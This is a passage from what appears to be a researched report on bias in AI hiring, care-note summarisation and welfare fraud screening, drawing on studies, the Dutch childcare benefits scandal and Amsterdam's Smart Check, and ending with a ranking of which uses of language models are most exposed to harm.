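| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes or no, with company details | Name | Black candidates +6 to 9 points |
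| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Score from 1 to 10 | Japanese first name | Women +0.16 on the scale |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven from 2023–24 | Hire or not | Name or pronouns | Women 14% more likely |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven from 2023–24 | Pay offer | Name or pronouns | Men higher in five models |
| Keita and colleagues | Five older models | Salary estimate | Name, pronouns and wording | Men +1.0% to 2.8% |
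| Tan and colleagues | 18 | Scoring, or choosing between two | Languages, activities, hobbies | Chinese and Caucasian candidates ahead; 6 to 7 points between best and worst groups |

The age of the models explains part of the conflict. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, was the only one that favoured white names in the largest test, but the recent models tested in Singapore still put Malay and Indian candidates last. Developers may have trained models to avoid the discrimination that American researchers usually test for, between Black and white names, and this training may carry over poorly to Tamil or Malay names. It seems to have carried over to one indirect American signal of race. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a university's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black institutions.

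A more explicit signal can produce a larger gap, as it did in the lending experiments. When Gerszberg and colleagues replaced gendered names with neutral names followed by pronouns, the pay gap roughly doubled in two models. Signals can also be unclear. When Keita and colleagues checked, models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions of a résumé almost every time, but the white version only 8% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they could not determine the group. Comparing "white" and "Asian" salaries in that experiment therefore partly means comparing a résumé without a clear racial signal to one with a clear signal.

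The choice of baseline also matters. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), adding a name from any of three racial groups to a nameless résumé lowered its rating from some models and raised it from others. A tester who compared only a Black name with no name could mistake this general reaction to names for racial bias.

The order effects that Roy and colleagues found can also distort a choice between two candidates, for instance if the woman's résumé always comes second. Tan and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders to avoid this. Experiments that show one candidate at a time do not have the problem.

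Because of these differences, an employer cannot look up a model's bias in a published table. GPT-4o mini alone has favoured women, men or neither, depending on the task and the signal. In its own tests, the employer also has to check for gaps in both directions, because a preference for women or Black candidates is unequal treatment too.

### Signs of class

Experiments that change only a job applicant's class seem to be rare. None of the experiments above gave models the Cabot and Clark résumés or an equivalent. This gap is serious because résumés contain many proxies for class. The available evidence mostly concerns signals that overlap with class.

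Schools are the best studied of these. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score 400 job-résumé pairs from 1 to 10. They replaced the schools on the résumés with Ivy League universities, historically Black institutions, women's colleges or lesser-known colleges. Changing the school affected scores in more occupations than changing the name to signal race or sex. In Llama 3.1, it affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in Llama 3.

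But even if the effects are common, they could be tiny. Llama 3.1's average score changed by no more than about 0.03 points when a candidate had attended a women's college or a historically Black institution instead of an Ivy League one. Those schools also signal sex and race, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat a white man from an obscure local college.

Unpaid internships are another likely signal of class, because people who need a wage often cannot take them. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) lists them with elite universities as potentially strong clues to class, but its data on real candidates covered only sex and ethnicity, so it could not measure the effect of either. The hobbies in the Singapore experiment, such as baking or building computers, were also chosen to signal sex and ethnicity rather than class.

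Career gaps may indicate unemployment, illness or years spent caring for a relative. In *BiasLab* (2026), the answers of all ten models leaned towards the view that people with employment gaps perform as well as those without. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would treat an applicant. A better test would be to insert a two-year gap into a résumé and measure the change in score.

The evidence suggests that models penalise candidates for nonstandard language. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) had models match writers to jobs, for instance by sending one jobseeker to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to one hiring plasterers. It found bias against dialect speakers. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Rao and colleagues (2025) in which models were biased against Indian interview transcripts compared with British ones. Rao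 and colleagues linked this bias to features of the language. Neither study isolates the effect of class, but both suggest that a model may judge a candidate's ability partly by how closely their language matches a standard.

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), the most direct test of class bias, found that four open models favoured university applicants of low socioeconomic status. This may not carry over to hiring, because employers have less reason than admissions offices to give credit for good results achieved in difficult circumstances.

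Researchers could close much of this gap by giving current models the original law-firm résumés. They would need to vary sex along with class, because privilege helped only the men in Rivera and Tilcsik's experiment. They should also change the surname, the hobbies and the financial-aid award one at a time to find out which detail affects the decision.

### Résumés written by a model

Many applicants now use a language model to write or improve their résumés, and employers may use the same model to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before these tools became common and had several models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between two summaries of the same person, without seeing who had written them.

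The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries to the human ones. After statistical adjustment for features such as length, tone and complexity, the bias ranged from 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and an otherwise similar human one 9 times. Better writing might still explain some of this preference, because no formula fully measures quality. But GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 tended to choose their own summaries even when human judges preferred the original.

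Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. The model picked four finalists from ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and five with its own summaries of the same people. Applicants with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. In practice, the advantage would depend on how many applicants use a model and would disappear if all of them used the same one.

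Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced bias further, to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3. Employers should be careful with the second method because a small model that shows no preference may just be bad at evaluating résumés.

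This bias could favour applicants who can pay for better tools, and Xu and colleagues warn that unequal access could widen existing inequalities. However, they did not test who uses which tool, and their results do not suggest that paying for the employer's own model reliably helps applicants. GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to its own. After the adjustment for quality, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own writing over that of other models, by 12 to 15.5 percentage points, far less than the preference for model-written summaries over human ones.

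The clearest disadvantage therefore falls on people who use no model. They may be poorer on average, as some may apply from an old phone or have never used a chatbot, but the experiment did not measure this. But model-written résumés could help some disadvantaged applicants. Xu and colleagues cite work by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which writing software improved the writing in jobseekers' résumés and led to more hires. Someone who writes English as a second language could use a free model to remove phrasing that might otherwise count against them.

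## Social services

A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but someone who needs home care or housing support usually has only one office to turn to. A language model can affect the outcome by summarising case notes, advising claimants or staff on entitlements, or flagging claims for investigation.

The clearest evidence that social services use language models concerns summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, reports that care services in the United States and Britain already use them to turn recordings of care visits into notes and to condense long files. Claimants and caseworkers can also ask an ordinary chatbot for advice without an agency buying a system. The best-documented systems for flagging claims are conventional statistical programs, but a language model could still influence an investigation by summarising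 the file that the investigator reads.

### Summaries of care notes

Rickman tested whether a summary changes with the sex of the person it describes. The source texts were social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, from the records of a London local authority. Rickman removed texts that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and had Llama 3 write a sex-swapped version of each of the others. A program then discarded pairs that did not match sentence by sentence, leaving 617. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and two older models, BART and T5, served as benchmarks.

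Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma's played down women's needs. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It described one man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and a woman with the same file as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair of summaries, a man's "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" became a woman's "health complications". Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in all the summaries, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than making up men's.

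The overall gap was small. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, so many pairs of summaries may have barely differed. The danger comes from individual summaries that omit a diagnosis. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a manager who reads that a woman is independent may give her fewer hours of help than a man with the same file, or make her wait longer. Meeting her in person should correct some of this, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct everything. The experiment measured wording and did not test whether it changed managers' decisions.

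Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. In hiring, that would count against men, but a bleak description helps someone who is asking for care. A tester therefore cannot assume that the group with the more positive summaries is better off. The tools that score tone are also unreliable. Rickman dropped one of three because it rated texts differently when only the sex changed, and the scores from the other two were almost unrelated to each other. Counting the conditions that a summary omits is more informative than scoring its tone.

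*Sex and gender in digital mental health* reasonably concludes from Rickman's results that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision. But the article misdescribes the bias when it reports that Gemma recast women's problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. In Rickman's word counts, BART, not Gemma, used "emotional" more often for women, and BART used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

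An authority should not treat Llama 3's result as proof that the model is unbiased. The notes came from one area and were no longer than 500 words, and Rickman cites other research in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when summarising material from Wikipedia. Rickman also tested only for bias by sex. The code is public, so an authority could adapt it to test for class bias by changing details such as a person's schooling or former job.

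### Advice on entitlement

Advice is easier to grade than a summary because the benefit rules often determine the right answer. A tester can invent a household, work out what it is entitled to, and ask the model the same question. The tester then asks again in a dialect, in another language, or with the spelling of someone who left school early, and checks whether the answer gets worse. Kearney and colleagues found that signs of a user's identity changed models' answers about government benefits, which is a good reason to run this test.

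Bad advice can also do harm that an agency never sees. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify, she may not apply. The agency would then have no refusal to record, so even a perfect audit of its decisions would miss her case.

Many questions about care have no set answer, which makes bias harder to judge. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested models' answers to counterfactual pairs of questions about the care of dying patients. Human graders judged that 91% of the paired answers should have been the same, and put the overall rate of bias at 26%. The graders differed significantly in how often they saw bias, so the 26% figure depends partly on who was grading.

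### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority ran a risk model on applications for childcare and rent benefits. The model scored each application by how likely it was to contain errors and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff, who decided whether the person was entitled to the money. New claimants received nothing until the check was complete.

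According to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, the model selected people partly by whether they had Dutch nationality and by the age of their citizen service number. The authority used the number's age to estimate how long someone had lived in the country, so deleting the nationality field would have left a proxy for it in place. Low incomes also raised the score for childcare benefit, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). No applicant was selected on nationality alone, but single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were all overrepresented among the roughly 79,000 whom staff checked between 2014 and 2019.

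Until the end of 2019, harsh rules let staff stop a parent's childcare benefit and demand repayment because a document was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Amnesty International points out in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that the reviewers did not know why the model had flagged a claim. The model also adjusted itself based on experience, which reinforced the bias against foreigners. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The journalist Heikkila describes a mother whose ordeal lasted nine years.

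In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the tax authority had discriminated. The regulator's chairman said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner", the Associated Press (2020) reported. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

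The model played a smaller part in the benefits scandal than it does in the version people often tell, where an algorithm falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that the model had selected just over 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the scandal. Most victims must therefore have come under suspicion in other ways. The model may have contributed to some of those cases too, because the authority also passed the model's risk scores to fraud teams. The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims.

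The official study also compared 1,200 claims that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. Staff had even telephoned about those claims more often (140 times, compared with 83). These findings offer limited reassurance because the benefits agency's own staff reviewed the files and the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. Even if staff apply a harsh rule equally to everyone selected, most of the harm still falls on the groups that the model selects most often.

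Other public bodies have used similar systems. Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* found that a Dutch agency that checked student grants for fraud until 2023 discriminated by race and socioeconomic status. In 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination recommended ending such profiling, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

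### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The program was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which caseworkers choose which ones to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations.

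The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type whose reasoning staff could inspect. The final version used 15 details about each applicant, including assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

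The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, objected, and the city dropped some variables in response. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Before the launch, the city ran the program on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results and compares several definitions of fairness. The city itself measured fairness by the share of each whole group that the program wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch people, so it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag someone in the first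 group.

By another measure, however, Dutch applicants fared worse. When the program flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a non-Dutch applicant. The city prioritized its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of each past case in training. It gave less weight to cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had warranted investigation, and more weight to cases in which they had not. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. This weakened the link the program had learned between suspicion and details associated with a non-Western nationality. The change nearly eliminated the gap by nationality, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

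The program processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction:

| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First version | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western nearly twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| After correction | Almost no gap | Men; the city did not try to correct this |
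| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not checked for. The correction for nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. This mismatch may explain why the program flagged too many applicants, but not why it became biased against women and Dutch people. The city had checked its correction on one batch of applications, and the people who applied during the pilot may have differed from the earlier applicants. The numbers were also small once the city divided 1,600 applications by group and counted only the mistakes.

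Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot program mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. But openresearch.amsterdam, which presents the city's side, says that the program appeared to work better than the old method and that wrongful flags fell. It calls the analysis of bias inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published its data and code, although the city ran the calculations on the real records and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

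Both accounts give the same reason for the city's decision to stop. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, had required that Smart Check not discriminate, and his staff could not show with certainty that it didn't. The project manager wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but Groot Wassink ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Smart Check is listed under the title *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register, one of the public inventories of AI systems that some governments keep. The entry still includes the claim that the program treats groups more equally than caseworkers do, though it marks the program as out of use.

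### What carries over to language models

The childcare model and Smart Check each calculated a score from a fixed list of details, unlike a language model, which can respond to anything in a file, including its tone. Amsterdam could inspect all 15 of Smart Check's inputs and see how each affected the score. An agency that gives a language model a caseworker's notes has no such list, and the notes may well mention the applicant's clothes or poor Dutch, details that Rotterdam's system used openly.

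Reweighting is also mostly unavailable to an agency that buys access to a language model. Amsterdam built its own training set, but such an agency can reweight only the examples it uses for fine-tuning, not the developer's original training text.

Amsterdam corrected its program and got good results when it retested it, but the bias returned in the live trial with new applicants. If that can happen to a simple program with 15 inputs, an agency has little reason to trust a single good test of a language model. The agency should start with a small trial in which errors have no consequences and have staff review some of the applications that the system did not flag.

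The limits of human review also apply to language models. Dutch tax officials made every final decision about entitlement, but they didn't know why the model had selected a claim for review. A language model could give a reason, but the lending experiments show that it may not be the real one.

### Why welfare systems are hard to test

A test for class bias in lending or hiring can compare a rich applicant with a poor one. In a welfare office, nearly every claimant is poor, so that comparison reveals little about how the system treats them. The childcare scheme was an exception because parents on high incomes also received the benefit, which allowed journalists to show that the model favoured them. For most benefits, a tester has to compare poor people with one another. For example, two claims could differ only in whether the person sleeps at a shelter or at a friend's flat, or in whether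 they have claimed for six months or for ten years. Some of these details affect entitlement under the rules, so the tester must first exclude those.

The four-fifths rule also works badly when the outcome is a rare harm. Suppose an agency investigates 7% of one group and 14% of another. The second group is twice as likely to be investigated, but the impact ratio compares the rates of the favourable outcome, which here are the 93% and 86% who avoid investigation. The ratio is 0.86 divided by 0.93, or 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold. A tester should compare the investigation rates directly.

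Agencies seldom know the correct answers against which to check a model's decisions. An agency investigates the claims it flags and learns little about the rest, just as a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even an investigation may not establish the correct answer. Amsterdam admitted that its staff's judgements of which cases deserved investigation were partly subjective, and its program was trained on those judgements. In care assessments, no later event, like repaying a loan, shows how many hours of care an 84-year-old needed.

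Official outcomes can be a misleading measure of a model's accuracy. Dutch staff reduced or stopped benefits in 60% to 70% of the applications that the childcare and rent model selected, but this high rate may reflect only the severity of rules that allowed staff to stop a benefit over one missing document. Complaints are no more reliable as a measure. The nearly 93,000 selected applications led to only about 3,700 formal objections, but a parent who doesn't understand the accusation or cannot afford a lawyer may never object.

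Claimants can rarely go elsewhere, which makes every mistake more harmful. A jobseeker whose dialect leads one employer's model to score them poorly might do better with another employer's, but a city has one welfare office. A delay can also harm claimants before anyone corrects the error, since rent falls due during the investigation. American federal rules treat many benefit decisions as high-impact uses of AI for similar reasons.

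### The case for using them

Refusing to use these systems also has drawbacks. Rickman notes that documentation takes up more staff time than any other task in health and long-term care, and that records can span decades. In some cases, people suffered avoidable harm because workers did not know important details in their files. A summary with some bias could still be better than a file that nobody has time to read. To find out, managers would need to compare the summaries with what hurried caseworkers notice in the files. Rickman's experiment did not include human summaries.

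Caseworkers are also inconsistent and biased. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. It promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why cities hold AI to a higher standard than people. One answer is that a program applies the same error to every claimant, while a claimant who meets an unfair caseworker might meet a fairer one next time. But a city can rerun a program on thousands of altered files and correct it, which it cannot do with a caseworker.

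The most promising use may be finding people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Hans de Zwart, a critic who advised Amsterdam to stop Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to do this. Mistakes would matter less, because someone wrongly invited to apply would only waste an afternoon filling in a form, whereas someone wrongly flagged by Smart Check could face a home visit.

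Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used a program that identifies applications qualifying for relief from city taxes and leaves the final decision to staff, according to the Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*. The program helps only people who have already applied. A program that searched for eligible people who had not applied would need its own test for bias, because members of any group it overlooked would keep missing out on relief and would receive no refusal they could challenge.

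## Which uses are most exposed

A use of a language model is exposed if bias in it would do serious harm and would probably go uncorrected. This is different from how biased a model is, which varies with the model, the prompt and the signal. An organisation can judge exposure before it has tested anything, by asking six questions:

1. How much does an error cost the person?
2. How many people does one system judge?
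3. How much free text, and so how many signs of class, does the model receive?
4. How much does its output move the decision?
5. How easily can the person notice an error and contest it?
6. How soon does anyone learn that the decision was wrong?

Adding up scores for the six questions would be misleading, because even a badly biased model does no harm if staff ignore its output, however high the use scores on the other five. The last two questions are about how long a bias can go uncorrected, since people have to notice an error before they can fix it.

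### How many organisations use AI

*Hidden Workers*, by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, suggests that about 60% of employers used software to filter or rank job applicants in early 2020. In its survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, 63% of employers had a recruitment management system, and more than 90% of those employers used it to filter or rank. The 90% figure is often misquoted as the share of American employers that screen applicants with AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, and employers could use very simple filters that need no language model. Nearly half rejected candidates for mid-level jobs over a gap in employment of more than six months.

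The claim grew as others repeated it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey as showing that over 90% of US employers rely on "hiring algorithms". Stanford HAI's article about the same research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, calls them "AI screening tools".

Newer headlines give similar numbers, such as the 87% in O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026), but using AI to hire can mean using it only to schedule interviews. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey by Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools, in which 79% of hiring managers said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% mentioned screening or ranking applications. SHRM, a human resources association, surveyed 1,908 human resources staff in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations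 used AI in recruiting. That is probably the best figure for hiring, although it covers all AI and tasks such as placing job advertisements.

Estimates of AI use across the American economy vary with how it is measured. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. A comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026) includes another survey from November 2025, also weighted by employment, which puts AI use at 78% and use of generative AI, including language models, at 54%. Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%, so the surveys must also differ in their respondents or questions.

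Finance uses more AI than most industries. In May 2026, 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used it, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Much of the AI used in finance is not based on language models. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of British financial firms used AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up only 17% of the uses.

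That share has probably risen since. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), found that 55% of the banks it surveyed already used general-purpose AI or AI agents in dealing with consumers, most commonly to detect fraud and help customers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of firms had internal workflows built on outside foundation models, and 54% used AI to model credit risk. Credit risk models are usually conventional statistical programs, so these two figures together don't show that half of lenders judge borrowers with a language model. Ivey (2025) reports in *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption* that many mortgage lenders are hesitant to rely on AI to issue loans.

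### Housing search

A home buyer can now search Zillow's property listings from inside ChatGPT. American law forbids estate agents to steer buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race, and *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do it. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. Some prompts also gave a preference, such as a short commute or a safe area for a family. The researchers ran each version 20 times, collecting 20,160 answers, and examined whether how often a model recommended a zip code was related to the racial mix of its residents.

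When the prompt stated only the buyer's race, at least one model steered buyers towards their own group in every combination of race and city. Usually only one model did this for Black buyers, but in Los Angeles more did, and the pattern was stronger. Adding a preference generally increased the number of models that steered. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude directed Black families mostly to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which had low incomes and high unemployment. For the same request, they mostly recommended the North Side to White and Hispanic families and to families whose race the prompt left out. But in Houston, some models directed Black buyers away from Black areas.

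The Chicago contrast is better evidence than the correlations, because a model that recommends the same white neighbourhoods to everyone would appear in the correlations to steer white buyers, even though it treats all buyers alike. The prompts also stated race, which few home buyers would do, and the models are now old. Samad and colleagues work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, the group that has sued over Regulation B.

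Their experiment did not vary class, but an earlier one they build on did. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 often directed people with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy for poorer tenants, to areas with fewer opportunities. Some of this could be sound advice, since a voucher covers rent only up to a limit, but tenants who never hear of the better areas cannot find out whether they could afford to live there.

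### Health care, education and insurance

Health care resembles social services because in both, a model reads years of notes written by many people. If one doctor describes a patient in stigmatising language, like that tested in *Artificial Intolerance*, the prejudice could affect later decisions about the patient. Some errors come to light quickly because the patient gets worse, but others never do, such as when a model understates a patient's pain and the patient puts up with it.

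In education, the most exposed use is probably sorting university applications. A personal essay may mention a ski trip or a night job, and its style hints at the writer's schooling. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, models favoured poorer applicants, so a university cannot assume it knows which applicants a model will favour. Marking coursework is less exposed, because students see their marks and can ask a teacher to check them.

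Published tests of language models in insurance seem to be rare, so its ranking is based on how insurance works. A model that reads customers' own accounts of a burglary or a flood might rate the fluent ones as more credible. A customer would notice a refusal, but would find it harder to tell if a neighbour with the same damage got a better offer. Samad and colleagues suggest that insurance, like housing, may need separate tests in each city.

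### The ranking

The table ranks one typical use in each field from most to least exposed. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Use | Cost of an error | People one system judges | Free text | Effect on the decision | Chance to notice and contest | When the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: screening résumés | Moderate once, high if repeated | Thousands per job, millions per vendor | A lot | Large, as many résumés go unread | Very low | Almost never for rejected applicants |
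| Social services: summarising files, flagging claims | Very high | One agency's claimants | A lot | Moderate, as staff decide | Low, as appeals are hard to use | Rarely |
| Health care: summarising notes, suggesting treatment | Very high | A hospital's patients, or more | A lot | Moderate, as clinicians decide | Low | Within days, or never |
| Education: sorting university applications | High | Thousands per university | A lot | Uncertain | Low | Almost never for rejected applicants |
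| Housing search: suggesting areas | Moderate but lasting | Potentially millions | Some | Moderate, as the user chooses | Very low | Almost never |
| Insurance: reading claims | High | A large insurer's customers | Some | Uncertain | Moderate | After a complaint, if at all |
| Lending: extracting and summarising documents | High | A large lender's applicants | Little | Usually small | Fair, as US lenders must give reasons | After months or years for approved loans, never for refused ones |

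Hiring is the most exposed use because a model can reject someone without any person reading the application, and the applicant seldom gets a reason. The employers that Bommasani and colleagues studied received an average of 2,404 applications per position, far too many for staff to read. An error in social services does more harm, and the claimant cannot go elsewhere, but a caseworker still makes the decision and there is usually some way to appeal. In health care, the clinician normally also meets the patient.

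Lending ranks last because a loan file is mostly numbers, a conventional program usually does the scoring, and a refused applicant at least knows about the refusal. Knowing about it protects applicants less than it seems to, since the reasons lenders give are sometimes too vague to help. A refused mortgage also matters more than a poor list of neighbourhoods, and the number of people affected could be very large. Agarwal and colleagues note that American lenders reported about 10 million home loan applications in 2023.

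The top two and bottom places in the ranking are easier to defend than the order in between. Education and insurance could easily swap places once someone measures how much universities and insurers rely on a model's output.

### Advice from a general chatbot

Chatbots that give advice about money or careers are among the most exposed uses, just below social services, even though they make no decisions. According to the Federal Reserve, 41% of the American labour force used generative AI in November 2025, though not all of them for advice. Users write in their own words and often explain their circumstances, so the model receives more signs of class than it would from most application forms. Users also see only their own answers, so they cannot tell when someone else got a better one.

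The harm can also last. Models have recommended lower salaries to women than to men. If a woman asks for $1,000 a year less because of such advice and is paid what she asks, she will have lost $10,000 after ten years, even if the gap never grows. Her employer's records would not show that the advice was the cause. An estate agent who steers clients can face legal action, but Samad and colleagues point out that there is no similar licence or recourse for a chatbot's advice.

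Giving advice is a less exposed use than hiring or social services because users can ignore the advice, ask again or ask someone else, whereas a claimant cannot ignore a decision to stop their payments.

Most checks before deployment also don't cover this use. No bank or agency is involved that could carry one out, and there is no selection rate to use in calculating an impact ratio. Only the developer can test the chatbot before release.

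### Small errors for many people

Total dollars lost can understate the harm that a biased model does to people who depend on the money. If bias in a shop's model wrongly denies a $50 discount to 2% of a million customers, those 20,000 people lose $1 million in total. If bias in a model that helps process 2,000 benefit claims leads the agency to wrongly refuse 1% of claimants three months of payments at $1,500 a month, those 20 people lose $90,000 in total. The customers' combined loss is eleven times larger, but each will hardly notice a missing $50, while a family that loses $4,500 may lose its home. Ranking the benefits model higher means giving a claimant's dollar more than eleven times the weight of a shopper's, which seems reasonable when the money was for rent.

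A low-stakes tool therefore seldom outranks a high-stakes one just because it affects more people. It can if the small losses keep falling on the same people, as they may in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues studied 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all through one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor's programs scored applicants on online games, so the results are not about language models. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

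The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so some of those people may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. The vendor also reused each person's game results for 330 days, which made similar outcomes more likely. But jobseekers also usually send much the same résumé to every employer, and if many employers screen it with the same few language models, one model's bias against a dialect or a career gap could hurt an applicant's chances at many of them.

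*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a good objection to the claim that shared screening tools cause unemployment. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a tool. Sharing changes only who they are, but that matters a great deal if bias selects them, and the same people could be left out in every round of hiring. The objection is weaker outside hiring. Lenders have no fixed number of loans to give out, and a benefits office is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, so a shared bias can increase the number of people refused.

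### What would change the order

If the worst outcome for one person matters more than the number of people affected, social services rank first. Health care might then rank second, since an error there can be fatal.

The order also depends on how well human review works. If caseworkers and clinicians mostly accept what a model writes, the model strongly affects their decisions, and benefits and care move above hiring. If they reliably read the original files, both uses could fall below education. The experiment in which biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions about résumés suggests that they are more likely to accept what the model writes, but nobody has settled the question for benefits or care.

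Lending would rise fastest, into the top three, if lenders let a language model read applicants' letters and bank statements and decide on loans. The model would then handle more free text and have more influence, and errors in lending already do serious harm. Hiring could fall just as far at an employer that uses a model only to schedule interviews, so an organisation should rank its own uses by what the model does in each, whatever its industry.

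## Methods for reducing bias

A developer that finds that its model associates women with unpaid loans can retrain it to weaken the association. A bank that only buys access to the model usually can't retrain it, but can change the prompt, the documents it gives the model, or the cut-off score. Retraining is worthwhile only if stereotypes inside a model make its decisions unfair, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether they do.

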